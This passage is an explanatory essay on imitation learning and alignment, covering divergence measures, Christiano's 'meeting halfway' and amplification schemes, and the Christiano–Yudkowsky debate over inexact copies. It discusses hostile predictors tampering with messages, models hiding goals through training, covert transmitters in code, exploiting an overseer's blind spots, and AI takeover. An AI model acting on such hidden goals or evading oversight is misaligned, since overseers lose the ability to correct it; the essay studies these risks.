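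*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities, ignoring signs. Here it equals

½ (0.95 + s + |0.95 − s|)

This measure is 0.95 if the robot always fails and 1 if it always stacks slowly. It is also 0.95 for any mixture in which the robot fails at least 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails scores no better than one that stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in the rest.

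Developers can also train a classifier to tell the robot from the human, and train the robot to fool it. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that a well-known method of this kind minimises a third measure, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Constant failure also scores best on this measure, and it scores best if the aim is for the robot and the human to get the same result as often as possible in separate trials.

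| Robot's behaviour | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Same result as the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.00 | infinite | 0.95 | 0.59 | 5% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails | infinite | infinite | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.25% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 1 | 0.69 | 0% |

The human would rank these three robots in the opposite order.

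Forward KL, which averages over what the human does, can't rank the robot's policies. The human stacks quickly 95% of the time and the robot never does, so the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does instead. Giving the robot a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fast stack by luck makes the divergence finite, but a robot that otherwise always fails still has a lower divergence (6.36) than one that fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly (6.51).

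Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL for a different problem. In their example, drivers avoid a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time, and the learner can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles. Forward KL makes the learner cover both sides and the space between them, so it often hits the tree. Reverse KL makes it settle on one side, which keeps the car off the tree, but in the block example reverse KL makes the robot knock over every pile. The results differ because the drivers sometimes do something safe that the learner can copy, whereas failing is the only thing that both the human and the robot can do in the block example.

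A slow motor wouldn't cause this problem, because Christiano imagined the user operating the AI by remote control. The human would be stacking with the robot's own arm and would be slow too. One commenter therefore wondered whether the example was instead about a model too small to imitate a person, and doubted that this would matter much. The reply was that a model can fail to imitate a person for many other reasons, such as having too little training data, getting stuck in training, or never having seen anything like the human's method.

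The same commenter suggested the *Wasserstein metric*, which measures the distance between two distributions of outcomes by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Suppose a slow stack is at distance 1 from a fast stack, and a collapse is at distance 10. A robot that always fails is then at distance 9.5 from the human, while one that stacks slowly 95% of the time is at distance 0.95, so the metric strongly favors the right robot. But somebody has to set those distances, and the commenter conceded that there may be no good measure for something like written answers to questions. Judging a slow stack to be much closer to the goal than a collapse also means rating outcomes, which imitation was not supposed to require.

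### A star that only the human can collect

In the second example in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the agent plays a video game. The example starts from a method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. In each round, a classifier is trained to separate the human's play from every strategy the agent has tried so far. The agent then searches for a new strategy that the classifier would label as human. If the classifier compared the human's play only with the agent's latest strategy, the classifier and the agent could cycle forever.

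The method assumes that the agent can do as well as the human on any scoring rule the classifier might learn. Suppose the human sometimes collects a star, which the agent can't learn to do. The classifier may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". Training then rewards the agent for collecting stars. The agent fails to do so, and it may finish with very few points even if it could have earned as many as the human by other means.

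The block-stacking robot fails because the human it imitates sometimes fails too. The game-playing agent fails because the classifier tells the two players apart by their clearest difference, which the agent can't remove. That rule is perfectly accurate, but it gives the agent no information about the rest of the game.

Christiano proposes fixing this by changing how the human plays. She finds out which behavior the classifier uses to identify her, either by looking at its weights or by playing and watching its guesses. She then stops collecting stars and tries to score as highly as she can without them. The developers train a new classifier, which has to rely on some other difference, and the process repeats.

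### Meeting halfway

The general version of this remedy is a game for three players. Hugh is the human overseer. Arthur is the AI system that is learning the task, and Eva is another AI system that tries to tell the two apart. The essay on meeting halfway on Arbital gives each of them a different aim:

- Hugh must always accomplish the task. Within that limit, he tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur.
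- Arthur receives no reward for the task itself. It earns 1 point when Eva guesses wrong and loses 1 when Eva guesses right.
- Eva earns 1 point for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. It must be a good enough learner to tell success at the task from failure.

Once Arthur is in use, most of its actions go ahead. Occasionally, the system pauses before Arthur's action takes effect and asks Hugh to choose an action himself, without seeing Arthur's. Hugh can first question Eva about how it will judge and get help from other AI assistants. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is whose. Because any action might be compared with Hugh's, Arthur should choose every action as if it will be.

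In the block-stacking example, Eva first learns that any pile finished in 3 seconds is Hugh's. Arthur can't match that speed, so Hugh slows down to 10 seconds. Eva can still judge by whether the pile stands, and Hugh can't remove that clue because he has to accomplish the task. Arthur can remove it by stacking slowly. Both players then produce slow, standing piles, and Eva can't tell them apart. Because Hugh has to succeed, Arthur can't imitate him by failing.

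Christiano says the scheme can teach Arthur whatever the *intersection* of Hugh and Arthur can do. He defines this through Eva. Suppose Eva can learn to divide all the ways of achieving a task into two sets, H and A, such that

- Hugh can't learn to achieve the task by any method in A, and
- Arthur can't learn to achieve it by any method in H.

Then the intersection can't achieve the task. If Eva can't learn any such division, the intersection can achieve it.

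Two agents can each do something that their intersection can't. Suppose Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, so Eva puts walking in H and crawling in A. Hugh can't crawl and Arthur can't walk, so their intersection can't move at all.

The result depends on what Eva can detect. If Eva saw only where each player started and finished, it couldn't tell walking from crawling, and the intersection could then include crossing the room. A less observant Eva lets Arthur learn more, but it may also fail to notice a crawler breaking the furniture on the way.

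Eva provides part of the safety. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, Eva will take it as a sign that Arthur chose it. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid catastrophes, and the system can reject any action that Eva thinks is probably Arthur's. The rest of the safety comes from the fact that Hugh alone decides how to achieve the task. Arthur and Eva are rewarded only for the result of the guessing game, not for any effect on the outside world.

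The intersection may be much weaker than either player. Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to know what would give him away, so Eva must be transparent, explain its judgements or let him learn by trial and error. In similar two-player systems at the time, training worked only if the two networks stayed at roughly the same level. Finding a method that suits Arthur may be much harder for Hugh than doing the task himself, because he has to know what Arthur can and can't do. In a later essay on training agents with rewards, Christiano wrote that it wasn't at all clear the idea could work.

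Christiano had hoped to combine the best of approval and imitation. One critic thought the scheme looked more like the worst of both, or at least no better than imitation. The critic argued that a system approximating ideal prediction will learn every human behavior it is able to learn. On this view, complaining that the system doesn't find its own way to stack the blocks is just wishing for a safe AI that solves the task.

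The critic is right about strong imitators. If Arthur can already copy the way Hugh normally works, asking Hugh to work more like Arthur can only make the demonstrations worse. But guarantees for ideal prediction depend on the predictor being able to represent what the human does, and the block-stacking robot can't. It can learn only the failures from the human's normal behaviour. It needs a demonstration of slow stacking, which the human will give only if she changes how she works.

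### Demonstrations that the assistant can copy

How much an overseer has to adjust depends on how much she trusts the assistant to infer her aims. Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* distinguishes liberal learners from conservative ones. A liberal learner infers the expert's goal and pursues it, perhaps by very different methods. A conservative learner has to do at least as well as the expert on every reasonable view of what she might want. The robot can't do this, because one reasonable view is that speed matters most. So the human has to adjust to a conservative learner. Christiano thought that hardly anyone had studied how to do this, but that researchers were probably doing it informally whenever they chose tasks and methods their systems could manage.

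If the assistant can do a task only in ways that no unaided human could copy, the overseer needs AI help to demonstrate it. For example, a person playing a video game could direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", and the character would supply the machine-like movements. Similarly, a walker could demonstrate crawling by driving a crawling machine. Christiano considers this the same problem as getting superhuman performance from imitation, because in both cases the human has to demonstrate something she can't do alone. A weak assistant with unusual abilities may therefore need amplification before it can learn even ordinary tasks.

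Robotics researchers have built versions in which the demonstrator is itself a trained program. They often train a teacher that has extra information, such as the exact position of every obstacle, and then train a student with only a camera to copy it. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, trained the teacher to get a high value of

reward − KL(teacher‖student)

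so it loses points for going where the student couldn't choose the same actions. In one test, a safe path ran through a field of lava. The teacher could see the path, but to the student the path and the lava looked the same. An ordinary teacher took the path, and students that copied it failed. The adapted teacher walked all the way round the lava, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

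In a harder test, a simulated drone had to avoid pillars. Every teacher succeeded more than 98% of the time, but students that simply copied a teacher succeeded only 5% of the time. The teacher received the pillars' positions directly rather than through the camera, so it often flew with the camera pointing elsewhere. The adapted teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and its student succeeded 46% of the time. Without the adaptation, the same system's student succeeded 38% of the time, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design, such as output layers that the teacher and student shared.

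Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, went further and prevented the teacher from using anything the student couldn't know. In their simplest task, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and has to reach one of the four corners, but only the teacher knows which one. An ordinary teacher heads straight for it, and a student that copied this teacher reached it 24% of the time, about as often as by picking a corner at random. The new method passes the teacher's observations through a network that learns to keep only the information the student also has. When the researchers tried to predict the target corner from the network's output, they were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This teacher has to search for the corner, which the student can copy, and both teacher and student reached it every time.

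| Task | Plain imitation | Messikommer and colleagues' method | Mammadov and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target corner | 24% | 37% | 100% |
| Cross a grid of obstacles seeing only ahead | 12% | 74% | 100% |
| Collect health items | 28% | 49% | 98% |

As a check, Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teachers. All the older methods then matched their teachers or came close, so the missing information had caused the failures.

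These are the best results for teaching what the student can copy, but they deal with a difference in what the teacher and student can see. A weak assistant may read the same emails as its overseer and still not understand them. The researchers could also retrain the teacher automatically over a huge number of attempts, while a human overseer has to work out which of her habits to change and then change them herself.

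For some habits, it is worth having the overseer demonstrate what she would do if she had the assistant's abilities. Suppose 10% of requests seem odd to her and she checks those with the client, but the assistant can't tell odd requests from ordinary ones. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) proves that an ideal imitator averages the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to it. This assistant would therefore check 10% of requests at random and let through 90% of the odd ones. If the overseer knew about this weakness, she could check every request while recording demonstrations. The assistant would then do the same, which is tedious for the client but much safer. This lets the overseer choose the tradeoff between tedium and safety, which the training loss would otherwise determine.

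### Moving from imitation to approval

The other response is to give up on copying and have the assistant look for the best thing it can do. Christiano called this falling back to maximisation. He thought it was sensible, and the only response that people really understood at the time. He still wanted to repair imitation because maximisation causes problems.

Suppose the human rates a fast stack 1, a slow stack 0.8 and a collapse 0. A robot that stacks slowly in a share s of its trials, and collapses the stack in the rest, has an expected rating of 0.8s, so its best policy is to stack slowly every time. The rating for a fast stack doesn't affect this choice because the robot can't stack fast. Imitation goes wrong here because it compares the robot's behaviour with the human's, whereas maximising the rating compares only actions the robot can take.

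Maximisation requires a source for the score. One option is to infer the human's goal from demonstrations, but demonstrations by a very able person provide little evidence about how she would compromise. If she always builds a perfect pile in 3 seconds, her demonstrations don't show whether she would prefer a tall pile or a stable one when she can't have both. She can express that preference by rating the robot's own attempts. This is the main argument for approval-based training when the assistant is weaker than the person it learns from.

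The experiments with missing information partly support the argument. Mammadov and colleagues also trained students directly on the reward, with no teacher, and these students succeeded every time in the two tasks where plain imitators succeeded 24% and 12% of the time. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* proposes a compromise, in which the student imitates wherever it could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly and learns from reward everywhere else. But the environment provides the reward in these tasks, and it is always correct, while an overseer's ratings are not always correct.

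Wei Dai suggested to Christiano that the problems with imitation might be less serious, and easier to solve, than the problem of a system exploiting flaws in the ratings. Dai asked why anyone would switch away from imitation.

Christiano suggested either limiting the KL divergence between the trained system and an attempted imitation, or using something like meeting halfway. The KL limit could bring back the original problem. Suppose the attempted imitation fails 99% of the time and stacks slowly 1% of the time. A robot that always stacked slowly would then have a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from it, so a limit of 1 or 2 nats would rule that robot out. One method Mammadov and colleagues tested rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher as well as for doing the task. It found the corner 28% of the time and never crossed the obstacles, although the task reward alone was enough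 for both.

Christiano mainly answered that developers have to fix the flaws anyway. Searching many actions for the highest-rated one is very useful, and a system that couldn't do this safely would lose out to others that used the method. Amplification also multiplies whatever searching the individual humans do, so a group trained purely by imitation would run into the same flaws. Dai replied that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one built into training, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many options to consider and which kinds to avoid, while training applies the same crude search everywhere. Christiano said he mostly hoped to solve the problem through security amplification. Dai had already taken that into account, and worried that breaking up the task might itself introduce flaws.

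### When the thing to copy is a whole group

In the same discussion, Christiano said he had written *Against mimicry* mostly with an amplified agent in mind. This makes the argument much harder to dismiss. A large model might have the capacity to imitate one person, but Dai pointed out that the assistant will eventually run out of capacity if the rounds of amplification and distillation continue.

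Each new assistant has to match the whole group in a single call, but a network of fixed size can store only so much and do only so much computation per step. If each round of amplification makes the group more capable, as the scheme requires, the network will eventually be unable to represent what it has to copy. Developers could use a larger network each time, but if the network grew as fast as the group's workload, a call to the assistant would end up taking as much computation as a call to the group, and distillation would no longer save any computation.

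Early assistants may lack capacity too, not just those in late rounds. Another participant thought AI would probably become capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk before it could imitate a human exactly. An assistant may therefore be unable to copy one person in the first round, improve until it nearly can, and then fall behind again as the target changes from one person to a group.

With written answers, the mismatch can have a worse result than a collapsed pile. Suppose a client asks a hard question that has 1,000 possible answers. The group finds the right one 95% of the time and otherwise says that it couldn't work the answer out. The assistant can't follow the group's reasoning, so all 1,000 answers look equally likely to it. If developers train it on forward KL, it says 5% of the time that it couldn't work the answer out and otherwise states one of the answers at random, so it is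 right less than 0.1% of the time. If they train it on reverse KL, it avoids any reply the group might never give. The only reply it knows the group sometimes gives is that it couldn't work the answer out, so it says that every time, and its divergence from the group is log 20, the same as the robot's.

One form of imitation therefore produces an assistant that bluffs, and the other produces one that always gives up. Perhaps the assistant could have narrowed the 1,000 answers down to 50 and said that it wasn't sure which was right. Neither form of imitation would teach it to do this, because the group never needs to reply that way and so never does. Ratings could teach it, and they should be fairly reliable for this question, because the group can usually find the right answer and check whether it is among the 50.

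## Arguments over whether an inexact copy stays aligned

An assistant that bluffs because it can't follow the group's reasoning is a bad copy, but it isn't hostile. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, argued over whether a copy can be bad without becoming dangerous. In March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote a critique of Christiano's scheme, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which was published with Christiano's replies inserted. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but disagreed about how hard they were and how much his plan depended on imitation.

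### Good people in a machine they don't understand

Yudkowsky's first objection applies even if every copy is perfect. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows only English and follows written rules for handling pieces of paper, so that the whole system holds a conversation in Chinese. If the conversation is a restaurant order, the person can't ask for a favourite dish. Yudkowsky expected a large group of copies, each working for one day on a fragment of a problem, to have the same limitation. People can apply their good intentions only to what they understand, so the copies' good intentions wouldn't affect anything that the group understands but none of its members do.

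Christiano replied that he thought misalignment comes from particular processes in a system that push towards bad results. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat, rather than rely on aligned parts to add up to an aligned whole. A commenter objected that the pressure is always there, since even human employees have aims of their own. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove it but didn't claim to have done so. He listed possible sources, including people's deliberate efforts to stay competitive, ideas that spread through a group because they are good at spreading, and occasional harmful planning in a person's own behaviour.

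Christiano also agreed that aligned agents could build something harmful by accident. In Yudkowsky's example, the agents train a system much smarter than themselves to win their approval, and the system learns to hack them. Christiano thought a group could improve without doing this, and wanted to settle the matter by testing how far people can divide up simple tasks. In the comments, he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. When someone asked for them two years later, he said progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

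### Doing X and nothing else

Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run any candidate on scrambled cubes, count its moves, and train an AI to write programs that score well. But a program might solve every cube while also switching the computer's memory in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals, and the developers would never discover this by testing it on more cubes. Yudkowsky calls this the *X-and-only-X* problem. Developers can easily check and train for X, but they want a program designed for X and nothing else. He thought that difficulties of this kind would together delay a careful team by about two years, while a careless team could skip them.

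If a trustworthy person would never hide a transmitter in a program, neither would an exact copy of her, so nobody has to foresee that particular risk. Yudkowsky was excited about Christiano's work for this reason. He then asked how much of this protection remains when the copy is inexact, and his answer depended on the kind of inexactness.

If the developers know for sure that the copy differs from Christiano only in being five IQ points duller, the protection is still pretty good, because a slightly duller Christiano wouldn't hide a transmitter. If they know only that people can't tell the copy from a human, the protection is gone, because the copy could have any harmful property that people can't detect. A copy whose outputs are close to the original's on some numerical measure isn't much better, since a clever opponent could choose small changes that matter a great deal, such as one digit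 of a bank account number in a long email.

More recent work supports this last worry. Developers often reward a model for results while limiting its KL divergence from a policy they trust. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this limit is no longer reliable when the divergence is measured from a Bayesian prediction of the trusted policy instead of the policy itself. For example, suppose there is one chance in a trillion that the overseer, if asked, would send her client's diary to a stranger. A model that always sent it would have a divergence of log 10¹², or 27.6 nats, from her policy, so a limit of 10 nats would rule it out. But a predictor that has never seen such a request might give her a 1% chance of agreeing to it. The same behaviour would then be only 4.6 nats from the prediction, which is within the limit.

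Christiano agreed that a perfect copy would solve the X-and-only-X problem. He didn't think anyone could make one, and said his approach had never depended on one.

### Too weak to use or too strong to trust

Yudkowsky thought imitating a person exactly was harder than outperforming them. Building a program that plays Go better than the master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar would mistake for his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that copied someone in every respect would need all of that person's abilities in addition to its own, and would probably be smarter than anyone alive.

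If developers need a superintelligence to start the scheme, they must have an unaligned one before any alignment work begins, and they would have to wait for it while other people built less capable but still dangerous AI. If they settle for a weaker AI, its output may not be very intelligent, very human, or known to be aligned. Yudkowsky thought that even imitating someone with an IQ of 90 thinking for one day would take a very powerful AI. He also asked why developers who could make a powerful AI imitate faithfully couldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly.

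Christiano chose the weaker AI, expecting imperfect copies that "mess up all over the place". He thought this was acceptable as long as the copies contained no process working towards a harmful result. Amplification would have to make up for any incompetence. He wanted a design in which the AI could be much less intelligent than the overseer and still be aligned.

A commenter described a thought experiment that he and Christiano had argued over. Suppose aliens tried to train humans as their assistants, and the humans tried as hard as they could to help and to avoid disasters. The commenter at first doubted that the humans would succeed, because they might need to know countless details of alien life. He later changed his mind, reasoning that there are few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to spot in advance. This supports Christiano's view that a helper can get a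 lot wrong and still be safe. But the example assumes the humans are already doing their best to help, and training would have to produce that motivation in an AI.

### Fourteen million days of human work

Christiano once suggested a way to get honest imitation from untrusted AIs. Developers would train about a million different predictors of the human, hoping that at least one was really trying to predict her. When the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask the real human and discard the ones that were wrong.

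Yudkowsky estimated what this would cost. Imagine that the group of copies passes around 10¹⁵ messages, and that a hostile predictor could take control by tampering with 10⁹ of them. It needs to put only a share δ = 10⁻⁶ of its probability on harmful messages, and it can copy the human perfectly otherwise. Each time the developers check a real message, the honest predictor gains on the hostile one by a factor of 1/(1 − δ). After n checks its advantage is

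(1 − δ)⁻ⁿ ≈ e^(δn)

A million checks therefore produce odds of only 2.7 to 1, and seven million produce about 1,100 to 1. With a million predictors in the pool, some hostile ones could gain an advantage of that size by luck, so Yudkowsky doubled the number of checks to 14 million. Each check takes a person a full day, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of human time. He suspected that the developers might have to repeat all of these checks for every bad predictor they wanted to remove.

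Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions, but gave no method. Yudkowsky's total is so high because he draws the messages at random. Checking only the messages on which predictors disagree would require far fewer checks, but there are so many possible messages that he couldn't see how to find those. He added in an edit that training a classifier to tell predictions from real messages might reduce the number of checks.

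He didn't think either method would work for inexact copies, and a calculation using forward KL shows why. The hostile predictor is only a millionth of a nat from the human, while an honest but clumsy assistant that checks with the client 1% of the time instead of 10% is 0.144 nats away, or 144,000 times as far. A contest that rewards accurate prediction would therefore eliminate the clumsy assistant almost immediately and keep the hostile one for millions of rounds.

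By 2018 Christiano had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors. He agreed that a plan that made AI a million times slower was useless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky set out what would change his own mind. He used D for the amount of imperfection a scheme allows, so a *D-imitation* is a copy with that much imperfection. A *DD-imitation* is an equally imperfect copy of a group that is itself made up of D-imitations. He would take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed that:

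- developers could build AI strong enough to learn both before some other AI ended the world;
- both would reliably keep the goodness of the people being copied;
- groups of them would be capable enough to end the danger from other AI projects, and the members' alignment would control what the group did;
- developers could either trust one AI to imitate faithfully or get faithful imitation out of many untrusted ones, using about 100 trusted people and slowing the work by a factor of about 20.

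### Oversight in place of exactness

Christiano's first substitute for an exact copy was *informed oversight*, in which an overseer smarter than the assistant examines its actions and can partly see how it chose them. For example, the assistant might share part of its network with a second model that explains the assistant's reasoning. An overseer who reads the finished cube-solving program may miss the transmitter, but she is much more likely to notice it if she can see that the assistant was considering how to reach a phone network.

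The second substitute was training for the worst case. Developers search for situations in which the assistant is especially likely to do harm, try to prove that it won't do harm, or learn enough about how it works to see why it won't. Christiano considered both informed oversight and reliability hard problems, and said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

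A weak first assistant is an advantage because the human overseer is much smarter than it is and can judge most of what it does. But she also needs accurate answers about its reasons, and *Paul's research agenda FAQ* acknowledges that nothing guarantees the assistant's answers match what went on inside it. Honest answers are probably the easiest way to earn a good rating, because lies tend not to check out. But a weak assistant may be unable to describe its own reasoning at all, and then it will give false answers without intending to lie.

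Even with informed oversight, an assistant could lead its overseer to a drastic conclusion through steps that she approves of one at a time, without deceiving her. Zhu thinks this could be a severe problem but not a fatal one, because a very clever human assistant could do the same.

### Predicting what the overseer would object to

Christiano's optimism also rests on two claims from his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), which argues for them without experiments. One is that predicting the overseer gets easier as models improve. His proposed agent does what its overseer wants in the short term, so it turns off when she presses the off button because it predicts that she wants it to. This takes only a crude understanding of people. Yudkowsky had suggested that such judgements seem easy only to humans. Christiano disagreed, arguing that it is much easier to tell whether a plan misleads someone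 than to invent the plan. A smarter agent should therefore be less likely to misjudge this, and if systems built in the near future can predict an overseer's reactions well enough, their stronger successors will too.

The claim is convincing for a fixed set of plans, but a stronger assistant also considers more plans. If a model of the overseer's judgement wrongly approves one in every 1,000 harmful plans, and the assistant's search finds ten, there is about a 1% chance that at least one is approved. If a stronger assistant's model is ten times more accurate but its search finds 10,000 harmful plans, the chance rises to about 63%. Christiano would answer that a well-trained assistant doesn't look for harmful plans. That may be true, but the safety would then come from what the assistant searches for rather than from how well it predicts the overseer's judgement.

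The plans also become harder for anyone to judge. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing new technology and must decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer has no idea what this means, so even a perfect prediction of her reaction would not help the AI decide. Amplification is supposed to solve this by giving her more capable assistants to consult, but the AI must then predict a whole group, which is harder than predicting her alone.

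Better prediction can also be misused. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) describes someone who behaves well by imagining what a mentor would say. A cleverer person can win arguments with the imagined mentor if it never becomes more detailed. But if it becomes detailed enough to include the mentor's blind spots, the person can exploit them to do things the mentor would condemn on reflection.

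Even if the claim is true and errors become rarer as assistants become more capable, errors will be most common in the first copies of the overseer, when she is deciding how far to rely on them. Christiano also limited the claim mostly to situations like those in training, and left unfamiliar ones to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system fail.

### Whether corrigibility reinforces itself

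Christiano also claims that a roughly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible. Most agents with slightly wrong goals would build successors with the same wrong goals. But an agent that wants to serve its overseer's preferences, and understands them only approximately, still knows that she would want it to understand them better, so it will help her correct it. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. The FAQ applies the idea to a chain of 100 assistants who each delegate to the next. By the end of the chain, their understanding of what the overseer wants would normally be badly distorted, but the distortion doesn't build up if each assistant is cautious enough to check when it is unsure.

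If an agent accepts correction only because it happens to share the overseer's long-term goals, a slight error in its goals gives it a reason to resist her, and its good behaviour disappears. Christiano conceded that some small changes to a mind would surely destroy its corrigibility. Developers would have to build agents for which such changes are unlikely.

Christiano thought corrigibility was easy to train. Yudkowsky often compared training to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes and produced people who care about hundreds of other things. Christiano answered in the comments that evolution involved no precautions. Nobody deliberately tested people in situations where spreading their genes conflicted with their other goals, whereas developers can run such tests, with help from an overseer nearly as smart as the system they are training. He also thought it would be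 much easier to breed animals for docility than for devotion to one precise goal, and that there was a reasonable chance people could breed docile superhumans with existing methods.

Gillen accepts that a cooperative assistant makes flaws easier to fix, but only the flaws that somebody can see. He imagines shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake, but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once they have fixed every leak they can find on the lake, they learn nothing more from testing and need a theory of waves and corrosion to know what else to strengthen. An AI faces the equivalent of the storm after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims.

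A hypothetical example shows how the two views can both be correct. Suppose each round of training adds ten flaws that tests can find and one that they can't, and a cooperative assistant helps its developers repair 90% of the visible flaws each round. The number of visible flaws left after repairs never rises much above one, as Christiano's ravine would suggest. But after ten rounds the assistant also has ten hidden flaws, which don't affect its test results.

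The assistant may not know about those flaws either. Gillen expects it to guess about future conditions much as its developers do. He considers slower training with constant testing, and reading the assistant's written reasoning, but thinks both would still miss problems that don't exist until conditions change. He therefore concludes that the iterative approach is nearly certain to fail. This is a gut estimate based on listing ways a hypothetical mind could pass every test and go wrong later, and he admits that this can exaggerate the risk.

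A weak assistant may be entirely willing to accept correction but fail to notice that it needs any. Its corrigibility can then improve only as fast as the overseer finds the mistakes herself.

### Alignment as ability grows

Christiano's plan treats alignment and ability as separate, so that a system can stay aligned while it becomes more capable. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this made sense. His post *ALBA*, about Christiano's system of that name, starts with a reward function r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. A human trains a first, limited agent, and increasingly capable agents then train their successors. If nobody thinks to test extreme situations, the agents' rewards will at best converge on r. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over, and the agent that trained it fully agrees because they have the same goal.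 The new agent then pushes the world far outside ordinary circumstances, where maximising r is probably disastrous.

No agent's goal drifted at the end, so it is hard to say when alignment was lost. Armstrong says that alignment was lost at the last agent in one sense, and at the first agent, or even the human, in another.

If *aligned* means trying to do what people want, none of these agents was aligned. They were trying to increase r, which made no difference while they were too weak to leave the range in which r matches human happiness. Armstrong's example therefore doesn't refute the definition, but nobody could have told by watching the early agents that they failed to meet it. A weak assistant's good record is evidence only about situations it can bring about. Christiano's agents are also supposed to care about what the overseer wants now, and she would presumably object to a takeover,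 but that helps only if they can still predict her objection in a situation unlike anything in their training. Armstrong thought ALBA was a good proposal in practice and that its problems were conceptual.

### A planner inside the copy

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that imitation might itself produce an agent with goals. A flexible model trained on human decisions should come to approximate the process behind them, including planning, but it won't reproduce that process exactly. For example, a human assistant planning a client's week stops at the end of the week, while a model imitating the assistant might learn to plan with no end date. Such a planner would have reasons to gather resources and avoid interruption. Krueger was quite unsure how much this mattered, and noted that the errors might be harmless or that developers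 might be able to rule out models that plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply to this and five other arguments in their defence of imitation, published in *AI Magazine* in 2025. They point out that an imitator has to account for all its training data. If people planned without limits, some of them would have tried to seize control of the world to secure their goals, and nothing in the data looks like that. A model in which people plan like humans most of the time and optimally in a few special situations is more complicated than one in which they always plan like humans, and no more accurate. If a small change would make the model fit the data better, training will probably make that change.

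This is a strong answer for an imitator that has finished learning. Krueger, however, has imagined neural networks learning in jumps, first discovering that people plan and only later learning how limited their planning is. The period in between could be dangerous, and an assistant that lacks the capacity to learn those limits might never get past it. It would also have to plan well to do much damage, so the risk is greatest for a model that plans well but understands people badly.

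Yudkowsky argued that any model able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself contain that planning ability. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but reply that the planning component needs to be given a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects. If the imitator uses this component to work out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured, the component returns the text of emails, and Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason why the imitator would send them.

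Cohen and Hutter also discuss a model that imitates well during training only to protect a hidden goal, which it acts on later. During training, the part with the hidden goal would only have to approve what the imitating part produces, which takes no intelligence. They argue that training should therefore gradually remove this part or put it to better use. They don't consider the argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

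One critic objected to Cohen and Hutter's basic argument that a takeover would be a poor imitation of any human. No human has ever had the chance to take total control, so nobody knows what an ordinary person would do with that much power. The argument also covers only pure imitators, not the reward training that follows imitation in Christiano's scheme. Cohen and Hutter themselves think that systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods are a serious danger.

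### Less able, mistaken, or after something else

People on both sides often call a copy imperfect without saying whether it is less able than the overseer, mistaken about what she wants, or pursuing something else. Yudkowsky's slightly duller copy of Christiano is only less able. Christiano's claim about prediction concerns mistakes, while the hidden transmitter and Krueger's planner involve a different aim. A commenter on Yudkowsky's critique pointed out that one of these flaws doesn't gradually turn into another. If the person being copied would never disguise a harmful plan as a harmless one, a copy that did so would have to contain a gross error.

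Suppose an assistant receives the message "Cancel dinner with Anna and put me on the earlier flight" and acts on it without checking, when the overseer would have checked. The assistant may be unable to see that anything is odd. It may notice, but wrongly believe that the overseer prefers speed to questions. Or it may know that the overseer would want it to ask, but go ahead because its training rewarded finished bookings. The assistant's behavior is the same in all three cases, so the developers need further tests to tell them apart.

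| Test | Less able | Mistaken | Pursuing something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the overseer would check this request | Little better than a guess | Confidently wrong | Right |
| Tell it that she always checks odd requests | Still misses them | Starts checking, including in new cases | Checks where told to, and cuts corners elsewhere |
| Compare its failures across many tasks | Scattered, and most common on hard cases | Explained by one false belief | All help to bring about the same result |
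| Let it think that nobody is reviewing its work | No change | No change | May get worse |

The first test is the most useful for a weak assistant because it distinguishes failing to understand what the overseer would do from failing to do it. If the assistant correctly predicts that the overseer would check but doesn't check, lack of understanding doesn't explain the failure. The last test is less reliable. An assistant that learned to pursue completed bookings may do so whether or not anyone is watching, since pursuing the wrong goal doesn't require deception.

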